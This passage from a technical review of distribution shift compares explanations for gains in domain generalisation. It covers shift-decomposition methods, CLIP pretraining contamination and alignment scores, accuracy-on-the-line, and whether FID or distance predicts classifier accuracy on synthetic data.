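| | Original | Night error cut to 0.25 | Target dusk error cut to 0.15 | Every error halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Harder familiar inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Changed link | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
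| New inputs | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Target error | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

If generated night images cut the night error to 0.25 and leave the other errors unchanged, the target error falls by 0.09, and the whole gain comes from new inputs. A method that makes the classifier better at everything would instead reduce all four components.

In the dusk column, better results on target dusk images reduce the changed-link part by 0.05 but raise the new-inputs part by 0.03, even though the classifier's results on night images are unchanged. The new-inputs part rises because it compares the total target error with the error on shared inputs, which has fallen. The three parts are therefore safer to read alongside the errors for each group.

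Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they already knew. In one test, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, leaving out information about education. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from that state.

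Cai and colleagues also trained models on samples with too many young people. When the source contained nobody over 25, DISDE attributed most of the loss in accuracy to new inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but scarce, inputs that were familiar but harder to predict accounted for more of the loss, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. In these cases the type of shift indicated which remedy would work, although they had created the shifts themselves.

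In their last experiment, Cai and colleagues examined why DANN, a method that aligns source and target embeddings, did no better than ERM on satellite images. The source pictures were from before 2013 and the target pictures from 2016 onwards. They applied DISDE to the embeddings instead of the images and found that DANN had reduced the loss due to changes in the embeddings, as intended, but had increased the loss due to a changed link between embeddings and labels. Zhao and colleagues had constructed this kind of failure with their two intervals, and this experiment found it in real data.

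Namkoong also worked on WhyShift (2023), a collection of natural shifts in tabular data. In it, changes in the link between inputs and labels were more common than changes in the inputs alone. The census example suggests this is because tables often omit variables that affect the outcome, and if those variables change, identical rows will have different outcomes. Adding generated inputs is therefore a doubtful remedy for many tabular problems, because the generator would reproduce the source's outdated link. The finding may not carry over to PACS, because photographs and sketches usually contain everything needed to recognise a dog.

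### Locating the subgroups and features responsible

A slight drop in average accuracy can hide a serious drop in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If a tenth of the patients account for the whole difference, accuracy in that group has fallen by 20 percentage points.

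The SHIFT method uses statistical tests to find groups for which performance has dropped. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance that matter. One test checks whether a change in the inputs has caused a larger drop than this in any group above the minimum size. A second test checks the same for a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. If either test finds a problem, SHIFT checks whether a change in only a few variables could explain it. For the inputs, for example, it supposes that the chosen variables have their target distribution and that the other variables relate to them as they do in the source data.

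SHIFT lists a set of variables as a possible explanation when the data do not rule it out. A small dataset will rule out fewer sets, so a long list may mean only that evidence is limited. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which variables are the real cause. They report that corrections based on SHIFT improved performance in their experiments on real data.

SHIFT tests only groups that occur in both datasets. In the example with day, dusk and night, it could find the worse performance at dusk but could not test the night images, which account for the largest part of the rise in error.

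SGShift, also from 2025, looks for the features behind a concept shift. It keeps the source model's predictions and adds a correction that uses as few features as possible to fit the target's labels. The features in the correction are the ones likely to be responsible for the shift.

### Equal input shift, unequal harm

SALT, a set of supply-chain records, is a clear case where the inputs cannot explain the differences in harm. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models on records from before February 2020, used records up to July 2020 for validation and tested on later ones. Lee studied conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels intended to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. Coverage is how often the set contains the correct label.

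Five of the eight tasks use the same six sales variables to predict different things. Lee measured the shift in each variable with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Three variables scored 1, the maximum, and three scored 0, so each of these five tasks has an average shift of 0.50.

| Task (what the model predicts) | Input shift | Shift in label frequencies | Reported accuracy change, in points | Fall in coverage, in points |
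|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 0.50 | 0.026 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sales group | 0.50 | 0.330 | +1.0 | 71.2 |
| Payment terms | 0.50 | 0.078 | +4.0 | 77.1 |
| Delivery terms | 0.50 | 0.085 | +7.6 | 8.5 |
| Shipping condition | 0.50 | 0.083 | +11.9 | 71.6 |

It is unclear whether positive accuracy figures are gains or losses. Lee defines the figures as test accuracy minus validation accuracy and describes the +11.9 as an improvement. But the column is labelled as a drop, and the table classifies the tasks with large positive figures as having concept shift, which would make more sense if those figures were losses. The size of the changes is still informative, because it differs by about 12 points between tasks with the same input shift.

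The scores are equal because the tasks have the same inputs, and any distance computed from inputs alone must be the same for all of them. The differences must therefore come from the labels or the models. The link between inputs and labels may have changed, or some models may rely more than others on the variables that changed.

Lee's other results support the second possibility. Across the eight SALT tasks, standard tests always detected a shift, but their measurements had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the fall in coverage. The LightGBM model's reliance on its most important variable predicted the fall better, with a correlation of 0.83. On the shipping condition task, coverage fell by an average of 71.6 points with LightGBM but by only 1.1 points in a single run with CatBoost, another method based on decision trees. The same shift can therefore affect two models very differently,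 so knowing its type will not always be enough to choose a method.

### Labels, density estimates and overlap

All these methods need labelled target data, so in domain generalisation they can help to explain a gain only after the final test.

The estimates of diversity and correlation shift also depend on densities in eight dimensions, where even large datasets are sparse. Diversity shift cannot exceed 1, yet Ye and colleagues report 1.07 for Camelyon17, with a margin of error of 0.80. On PACS, their estimates for single domains and data splits ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with one network, and another network gave 2.68. Narrower bell curves also make two datasets look more separate, because a single curve falls below 10⁻¹² of its peak at about 7.4 times its width from its centre. The estimates can distinguish PACS from Colored MNIST, but a moderate fall in diversity shift after adding generated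 images could be an artefact.

DISDE avoids estimating densities directly but needs the source and target to overlap. If a domain classifier can separate photographs from sketches perfectly, there are no shared inputs to compare. If it is nearly perfect, a few unusual images determine the result. Describing each image less precisely, as the example did with time of day, creates more overlap, but the changed-link part then includes the effects of everything the description leaves out. If the target's dusk images were foggier than the source's, DISDE would count the extra errors as part of a changed link, even though every image still had the correct label.

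## The view that the gain comes from pretraining or from higher accuracy everywhere

The three networks that Sivaprasad and colleagues compared differed by 18 points on sketches, although the distance from source to target was the same for all of them. Pretraining may explain the difference, since a network may do well on a target because it saw similar images earlier. Some classifiers may also be better on every dataset, including the target. If either explains a gain, measuring the distance from source to target will not reveal the cause.

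### Similar images in the pretraining data

CLIP is the usual test case for pretraining. It can classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing an image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest caption. It does well on sketches and paintings, but its training images come from the web, which contains many of both.

To find out how much this matters, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, scored each test image t by its similarity to the nearest image in the training set D:

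s(t) = max cos(φ(t), φ(x)), over all x in D.

Here φ is the embedding from a fixed CLIP network. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a test image with an exact duplicate in the training set scores 1.

One of their test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's thousand classes. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that scored about 0.38 and up to 69% of those that scored close to 1. This is only a correlation, and clear, conventional sketches may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web. So the researchers also removed images from the training data and retrained CLIP.

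The researchers used ImageNet to set how much similarity to allow. For each test image in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that was more similar than that. If the best ImageNet match scored 0.6, for example, they would remove a web image scoring 0.7 but keep one scoring 0.5. They started with 201 million images from ImageNet and a de-duplicated version of the web dataset LAION-400M. Pruning removed 8.3 million of them, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy on it from 72.9% to 69.5%.

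The closest matches therefore account for about five points of CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect an equally accurate network on ordinary ImageNet images, trained on ImageNet alone, to classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly.

### Removing a whole domain

Pruning removes a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test image, but it leaves many sketches of other things, from which CLIP can still learn how sketches depict objects. Some of the same researchers studied this problem, which they call domain contamination, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They then trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set thresholds strict enough to give 98%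 precision on validation images for both natural images and renditions. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier pruning for all the ImageNet test sets were renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, and on sets of the same size in which renditions replaced some of the natural images. These are the average accuracies, on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind:

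| Training set of 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The training set stayed the same size, so this is much better evidence than a correlation. Adding more natural images did not close the gap either. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, the network trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as one trained on a random sample. Natural images did help a little, because a network trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given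 accuracy.

A count of close matches can therefore make pretraining look unimportant even when it has taught the network the target's style. Running a domain classifier over the pretraining data is a better check, if the data are available. The result also supports a broader version of the closeness view, in which the relevant distance is between the target and everything the network has seen, including its pretraining data.

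### The alignment score

Both studies tested CLIP without further training. Domain generalisation researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained network on the source domains before testing it, which might make the pretraining matter less. Teterwak and colleagues examined this with an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. They fine-tuned it with VL2V-SD, a method that trains the network to reproduce a blend of CLIP's own image and text outputs, and tested it on five DomainBed datasets.

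Similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that similar pretraining images help only if the network has learned them well. For example, CLIP learns little about the word "horse" from a web sketch of a horse if the caption gives only the artist's name.

They therefore proposed an alignment score, the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of a caption naming the image's correct class, such as "a photo of a horse".

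1. Before fine-tuning, they calculated the score for every target image.
2. They fine-tuned the network on the source domains and recorded whether it classified each target image correctly.
3. They grouped the images into bins by score and calculated the accuracy in each bin.

Accuracy rose from almost zero in the lowest bins to nearly 100% in the highest. The same trend appeared with other methods and in each dataset separately. Averaging the alignment score with image similarity did not visibly improve the prediction.

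It's less clear that this explains anything. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class whose caption is closest to the image, so a high score for the correct caption usually means that the pretrained network already classified the image correctly. The result shows that fine-tuning preserved most of those correct predictions, but not where they came from. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about their origin.

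Wrong labels also exaggerate the trend at the low end. Among the images that the researchers checked by hand, every Office-Home image with a score below 0.05 had the wrong label, as did 65% of such images in DomainNet. When a network recognises one of these mislabelled images correctly, its answer is counted as an error.

### Well-aligned and poorly aligned target images

Teterwak and colleagues next used the score to divide the test images. They discarded images below 0.15, where wrong labels were common, and above 0.40, where images often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to climb. They called the upper group "in-pretraining" and the lower group "out-of-pretraining", and released the lower group as DomainBed-OOP. These names can mislead, because the split depends on how well an image matches its caption, not on whether similar images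 were in the pretraining data.

Every method trained on the complete source domains. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Method | What it does | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | Aligns the source domains' embeddings | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
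| LP-FT | Trains the last layer first, then the whole network | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SAGM | Looks for flat solutions | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| SWAD | Averages weights over a period chosen on source data | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Attention tuning | Updates only the attention layers | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| MPA | Averages weights after an initial period | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| VL2V-SD | Reproduces a blend of CLIP's outputs | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
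| MIRO | Keeps the features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with MPA | Combines the two | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | Keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Oracle | Also trains on the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Every fine-tuned method except the oracle did at least 24 points worse on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. When Teterwak and colleagues instead split the data by similarity to the nearest pretraining image, the average difference was only about 6 points, and on VLCS accuracy was higher on the less similar images.

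In the first two rows, which matter most for explaining gains, the pretrained network beats ERM by 6.0 points without seeing any source data. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered the network's accuracy on every dataset except Terra Incognita. CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points, so using the pretrained network without fine-tuning would have achieved almost half of that gain.

On PACS, the pretrained network alone would have achieved all of CLIPood's gain over ERM. ERM scored 85.2%, CLIPood 96.8% and the pretrained network 97.0%. Among the images left after those with extreme scores were discarded, CLIPood corrected 132 of the pretrained network's mistakes and made 194 new ones. A gain over ERM can therefore come largely from avoiding the damage that ERM does to the pretrained network. The methods that did best here each average weights, freeze part of the network or keep it close to CLIP, which fits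 the pretraining explanation well.

Teterwak and colleagues go further and conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining instead of learning new features from the source. The evidence for this is mixed. CLIPood improves on the pretrained network by 9.0 points on poorly aligned images and by 5.7 points on well-aligned ones, so it seems to learn something. But Teterwak and colleagues chose the poorly aligned images because the pretrained network scored badly on them, so almost any other classifier would compare well with it on those images. CLIPood also does no better on them than the older combination of MIRO and MPA.

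Some of the poorly aligned images may be difficult in themselves. The labelled object tends to be smaller in them, and even the oracle scores 15 points lower on them. DINOv2 uses no captions, and the split was based on the other network's captions, but with MIRO and MPA it still scored 85.0% on poorly aligned PACS images, compared with 97.1% on well-aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining collections, but images that are hard for any network would produce the same result.

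Pretraining almost certainly matters a great deal overall. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with MPA reached 36.3% on PACS, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained CLIP network, although the two networks also differ in design. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a pretrained network already placed PACS images of the same class in connected groups across source and target domains, and that training with ERM scattered them more. Part of their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which does not preserve distances reliably.

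An appendix result from Teterwak and colleagues supports the closeness view. They measured each target image's similarity to its nearest source image, instead of its nearest pretraining image, and found a strong correlation with accuracy on Office-Home. Source images have the right labels, so a close match among them is more likely to be useful than a web image with an irrelevant caption. Teterwak and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because the pretrained network does well without any source data. The correlation also doesn't show that moving the training data closer to the target would raise accuracy, because it was measured across images within one dataset, where those near the source may be easier for other reasons.

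### The generator's training data

Pretraining can also affect a gain through the image generator. A classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may have had no sketches in its training data, while the generator that supplies its extra images was trained on a web collection containing many.

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, tested whether generation was necessary. They trained classifiers on one PACS domain and tested them on the other three, adding images made by the generator Stable Diffusion from prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". For comparison, they used the same prompts to search the generator's own training data and added the pictures they found. With ResNet-18, a small network, average accuracy was as follows:

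| Added images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 58.7% |
| Training images edited by the generator | 74.0% |
| Images retrieved from the generator's training data | 80.8% |
| Images generated from text alone | 82.3% |

Retrieval gained 22.1 points, compared with 23.5 for the best generated images. When photographs were the source, retrieval did better than generation, at 75.5% against 71.3%. It was also the best method on Office-Home, but it did worse than generation from text on DomainNet and NICO++ (a larger dataset related to NICO).

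Retrieval was also worse than most kinds of generation at breaking misleading links, such as the one between hair colour and gender in CelebA. Unlike a generator, retrieval can't combine familiar things in new ways.

On PACS, then, most of the gain required only a large collection of pictures and a way to search it. The pictures may still have helped because they were close to the target, since retrieved sketches are presumably closer to it than photographs are.

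These prompts named the target domain, which strict domain generalisation does not allow. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the editing experiment with ResNet-50, turning the training images into every domain except the target. Average accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.4% when they included the target and 62.0% for ERM. They concluded that a precise description of the target is unnecessary.

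The average hides large differences between sources. Leaving out the target lowered accuracy by 5.4 points when photographs were the source and by about 1.5 points for paintings and cartoons, but raised it by 6.8 points for sketches. Even without the target, the edited images beat ERM with all four sources, which supports variety over closeness to a named target as the explanation. But leaving a domain out of the prompts does not remove it from the generator's training data, and what the generator learned from that domain may influence the other images it makes.

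### Accuracy on the line

Pretraining is one reason a classifier may do better on the target than its source data would suggest. Another is that the classifier is more accurate everywhere, which requires no special connection with the target. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on a source dataset and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted target against its accuracy on held-out source data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks.

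For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, once the researchers had applied the probit transform to both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy can represent a large change in quality. The line is

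Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where a is the slope and b the intercept.

The linear fit was very close for some shifts. R² was 0.997 across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite images from different years. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of source data moved models along the line but not off it.

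The distance between source and target is fixed in each of these plots, so it can't explain why one model does better than another. Bounds based on that distance only limit how far the two accuracies can differ, and they allow far more scatter than Miller and colleagues found. But none of the shifts just described replaces photographs with drawings, so these results don't show that accuracies on PACS also fall on a line.

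### The part of a gain above the line

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020, effective robustness, that separates general improvement from improvement specific to the target. It is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy:

target accuracy − Φ(a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b),

where Φ converts a probit back into an accuracy.

We can apply this to the gain on sketches from 79.3% to 84.8%. We assume that ERM lies on the line and that the slope is 1, and we use invented accuracies on held-out source images of 97% for ERM and 98% for the new classifier.

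1. The probits of the source accuracies are 1.881 and 2.054, a rise of 0.173.
2. The probit of ERM's target accuracy, 79.3%, is 0.817. With a slope of 1, the line predicts 0.817 + 0.173 = 0.990 for the new classifier.
3. Converting back gives a predicted target accuracy of 83.9%.

So 4.6 points of the 5.5-point gain lie along the line, and 0.9 points lie above it. The table shows how much this split depends on the assumptions.

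| Source accuracy of the new classifier | Slope | Predicted target accuracy | Gain along the line | Gain above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (unchanged) | Any | 79.3% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 97.5% | 1 | 81.5% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 1 | 83.9% | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 98% | 0.5 | 81.7% | 2.4 | 3.1 |

A half-point difference in source accuracy can affect the calculation more than anything else. If researchers held out a fifth of the 6,062 source images, an accuracy of 97% would have a standard error of about half a point. Dividing the gain reliably therefore requires many held-out images, and enough ordinary models to estimate the slope.

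For CLIP, the difference is too large for such errors to matter. When trained on data pruned for ImageNet-Sketch, it scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 31 points. The pruning study attributed this to the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues later trained CLIP on natural images alone, its effective robustness stayed high on unusual photographs and fell sharply on renditions. Much of the 31 points probably came from renditions that pruning had left in the training data.

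Pretraining does not always move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as other networks on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a different line on photographs from wildlife cameras.

A gain along the line still has to be explained. For instance, generated images might improve accuracy on both the source and the target because they are varied. Variety would then be the cause, and the line would show only that the benefit isn't specific to the target.

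### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no such regularity. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance for two classes) to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The trend was also weak for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions, especially Gaussian noise. Effective robustness means little for such shifts because there is no reliable prediction of target accuracy to subtract.

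Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can even make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. They prove a lower limit on the target error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Relying on misleading features, such as the grass behind the horses in the earlier example, can have the same effect, because it may raise source accuracy while lowering target accuracy.

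Researchers used this kind of case in 2025 to argue that benchmarks are poorly specified when target accuracy rises in line with source accuracy. If the classifiers that do best on the source also do best on the target, relying on misleading links has evidently not lowered their target accuracy much. A method can't score higher on such a benchmark by removing those links, and its failure to beat ERM there is little evidence about whether it would help where the links do change.

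The argument is weaker for methods that aim to handle unfamiliar styles. Ye and colleagues estimated that PACS has no correlation shift, so it is not a good test of whether a method removes misleading correlations, but it can still test whether a classifier works on sketches.

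## Does a smaller measured distance go with higher accuracy?

If generated images help by bringing the training data closer to the target, training sets closer to a target should usually give higher accuracy on it. The other explanations don't require this. More varied images, for example, could raise accuracy while the distance stays the same or grows. Few studies report both a distance and an accuracy for several training sets, and their results conflict.

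### Lower FID with higher accuracy

Yuan and colleagues compared FID with accuracy in their PACS experiment, where they trained classifiers on one domain and tested them on the other three. The first four columns below give the FID from the training images to each target domain. Accuracy is the average over all sources and targets with ResNet-18.

| Added images | Art | Photo | Sketch | Cartoon | Average FID | Average accuracy |
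|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 264.2 | 311.7 | 358.0 | 221.7 | 288.9 | 58.7% |
| Training images edited with SDEdit | 250.1 | 296.9 | 354.3 | 210.1 | 277.8 | 72.7% |
| ControlNet (follows the structure of a training image) | 249.8 | 294.9 | 354.4 | 210.9 | 277.5 | 72.3% |
| Retrieved from the generator's training data | 249.0 | 294.6 | 354.0 | 210.2 | 276.9 | 80.8% |
| Generated from text alone | 251.3 | 291.1 | 353.6 | 211.3 | 276.8 | 82.3% |

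The correlation between the last two columns is −0.91, and Yuan and colleagues describe a general negative relationship. They add that the augmented sets' FIDs are too similar for FID to be a sensitive guide to accuracy.

The change in FID is a poor predictor of how much accuracy improves. Adding edited images lowers FID by 11.1 and raises accuracy by 14.0 points. Replacing the edited images with images generated from text lowers FID by only another 1.0 but raises accuracy by another 9.6 points. Of the four augmented sets, the images generated from text also have the highest FID to art and cartoons, although they give the best accuracy overall.

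Some of the 11-point fall in FID may come from sample size, because adding images enlarges the training set, which reduces FID's bias.

Among the four augmented sets the correlation is stronger, at −0.96, but these sets form two pairs. SDEdit and ControlNet start from training images and score about 72.5%, while the other two methods generate images from scratch and score above 80%. Almost any property that differs between the pairs will correlate strongly with accuracy. Variety is an obvious candidate, because images generated from scratch don't inherit the composition of training images.

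Near-copies of the test images don't explain the ranking either. Yuan and colleagues counted pairs of training and test images with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the embedding of a ResNet-50. These made up between 0.03% and 1.22% of pairs, and the most similar ones were not duplicates. For sketches, ControlNet had the largest share of these pairs and images generated from text had the smallest, the reverse of their order in accuracy.

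In *Beyond Objects*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied classes that differ only in small details, such as two versions of the Boeing 747. They fine-tuned an image generator on a few real images per class, using captions that described each image's background and pose. They then generated images of every class with backgrounds and poses drawn from the whole dataset. With ten real images for each of 100 aircraft classes, a ResNet-50 reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 68.0% with DataDream, an earlier method that also fine-tunes the generator.

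They also computed FID between the generated images and the real training images for each class. Their method's FID was lower than DataDream's in 91 of the 100 classes, by more than 5 in 29 of them, and was never more than 3.44 higher. The most common value was about 26 for their method, 31 for DataDream and 37 for Diff-II, whose accuracy was 62.8%. The three methods rank in the same order by FID and by accuracy.

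Yang and colleagues suggest that closer alignment with the real data explains the gain. This may be true, but they compared accuracy only for the whole dataset. They could have compared the 100 classes to see whether accuracy rose most where FID fell most. Their test images also come from the same distribution as the real training images, so they measured ordinary accuracy with little data, not accuracy under a shift.

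Variety increased at the same time. When they took backgrounds and poses only from an image's own class, accuracy was 64.4%. Ten general descriptions borrowed from Diff-II gave 66.5%, and 100 backgrounds and poses invented by a language model gave 72.1%. Drawing on every background and pose in the real images gave the full 73.8%. The invented contexts therefore gave 7.7 points of the 9.4-point gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that variety is crucial but not the whole explanation. FIDs for these four training sets would have helped show whether the last 1.7 points came from a smaller distance.

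### Higher accuracy with higher FID

In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel and colleagues deliberately made synthetic images less realistic by repainting a chosen share of a diffusion model's images in the styles of 1,000 paintings. An earlier study of adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images altered to fool a classifier, had claimed that generated data with a low FID lead to high accuracy on both clean and altered images. Siedel and colleagues tested whether FID predicts how useful synthetic images are for training, measuring accuracy on clean images and on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur.

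Their method passes an image and a painting through a network, and in each channel of features it replaces the image's mean and standard deviation with the painting's:

AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s)(c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s).

Here c and s are the features of the image and the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. A decoder then turns the result back into an image. FID compares means and covariances in the embedding of a similar network, so Siedel and colleagues expected FID to rise sharply.

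| Share of synthetic images stylised | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-100 | FID, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 3.32 | 17.67 |
| 10% | 3.56 | 3.27 | 13.99 |
| 20% | 5.97 | 4.53 | 13.94 |
| 40% | 13.32 | 9.55 | 16.28 |
| 50% | 18.05 | 13.06 | 18.47 |
| 80% | 36.06 | 27.46 | 28.87 |
| 100% | 52.03 | 41.12 | 39.12 |

On both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, accuracy peaked at FIDs more than twice the lowest measured. With CIFAR-100 training sets that were 70% synthetic, accuracy on clean test images peaked when 40% of the synthetic images were stylised, at an FID of 9.55. Accuracy on corrupted images peaked with 50% stylised, at an FID of 13.06. The lowest FID was 3.27. With TinyImageNet training sets that were entirely synthetic, the two peaks came at FIDs of 28.87 and 39.12, and the lowest FID was 13.94.

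All these FIDs compare the synthetic images with the original training data. The clean test images come from the same distribution as that data, so the result on clean images is evidence against FID as a predictor of accuracy. Real images made up the other 30% of the CIFAR-100 training set and would have reduced the set's overall distance from the original data, but that distance presumably still grew as the stylised share increased.

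The original data are the wrong reference for the corrupted test images. Blurred or noisy images might be closer to stylised images than to clean ones, and the higher accuracy would then fit the view that a smaller distance goes with higher accuracy. Siedel and colleagues did not measure the distance between the corrupted and stylised images.

This matters because stylisation helped mostly on corrupted images. In a separate comparison at tuned settings, adding stylisation to synthetic data raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 52.0% to 63.7%, but only from 80.3% to 81.3% on clean ones. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 39.2% on corrupted images and fell from 73.4% to 73.1% on clean ones. The evidence against FID on suitable test data is therefore based on accuracy differences of about one percentage point.

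Siedel and colleagues think stylisation helps because it replaces the generator's flawed textures with arbitrary ones, so the classifier has to learn shapes. If they are right, the change in texture that makes the images more useful also raises their FID. An embedding that responded mainly to shape might show little increase in distance, which could reduce or remove the mismatch between distance and accuracy.

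### When small distances offer no guarantee

Odunlami and colleagues explain theoretically how a distance can be very small while the error on real data is very large. They consider a two-class classifier trained only on synthetic data and assume that synthetic and real data share the same labelling rule. The outcome depends on how much of the real data's support the generator covers.

If the generator covers every kind of real image, good results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. Suppose no kind of image is more than four times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. A classifier that mislabels 1% of synthetic images can then mislabel at most 4% of real ones. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, as the synthetic training set grows, their upper limit on the extra error shrinks at the same rate as with real training data, up to a constant factor. In a small simulation, they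 trained networks on points from a disk and tested them on points from a ring inside it. The error fell about as fast as when they trained on points from the ring, but results varied more when the training set was small.

If the generator covers only part of the real data's support, the synthetic data does not constrain the classifier on the rest. Suppose the generator never produces 30% of the real images. A sufficiently flexible family of classifiers then includes one that does almost as well as possible on synthetic data and as badly as possible on that 30%. More synthetic data cannot rule it out, because it behaves like a good classifier on synthetic images. If the real and synthetic supports do not overlap at all, the same problem affects all the real data, and the error on it can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

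Two datasets can be very close together even if their supports don't overlap. Suppose every synthetic example is a number with an even third decimal, such as 0.412, and every real example is the next number up, such as 0.413. Moving each synthetic example by 0.001 turns one dataset into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. Yet total variation, another standard measure, is at its maximum of 1. A classifier that applies the correct rule when the third decimal is even and the opposite rule when it is odd would get every synthetic example right and every real example wrong.

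Odunlami and colleagues looked for this situation in images. They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear with a vision-language model, then used the captions as prompts for four recent image generators. The generators produced 32,200 synthetic images with much the same content as the photographs. Within each class, a domain classifier separated real from synthetic images almost perfectly, even though many of the synthetic ones looked photorealistic.

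Their deliberately bad classifier had an error of 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones, which also suggests that the supports are mostly separate. If the two kinds of image had overlapped substantially, the correct and inverted labels would have conflicted, and no classifier could have fitted both. Testing only on synthetic images would not reveal the classifier's high error on real ones.

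The results from the 90 ordinarily trained networks are more reassuring, because their errors on synthetic and real images were correlated. But this is not a correlation between distance and accuracy. For any one generator, the distance between synthetic and real images was the same for all 90 networks, so it cannot explain why some did better than others.

### A condition that restores the guarantee

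The classifier that checks the third decimal has to reverse its answer between 0.412 and 0.413. A Lipschitz condition limits such abrupt changes. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for input x, with positive scores meaning one class and negative scores the other. The condition is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant. If the score went from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.001, L would have to be at least 2,000.

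Odunlami and colleagues also require the true log-odds of the label, f*(x), to satisfy such a condition, with constant L*. They then draw a ball around each synthetic example that the classifier labels correctly, with radius

r(x) = min(|f(x)|/L, |f*(x)|/L*).

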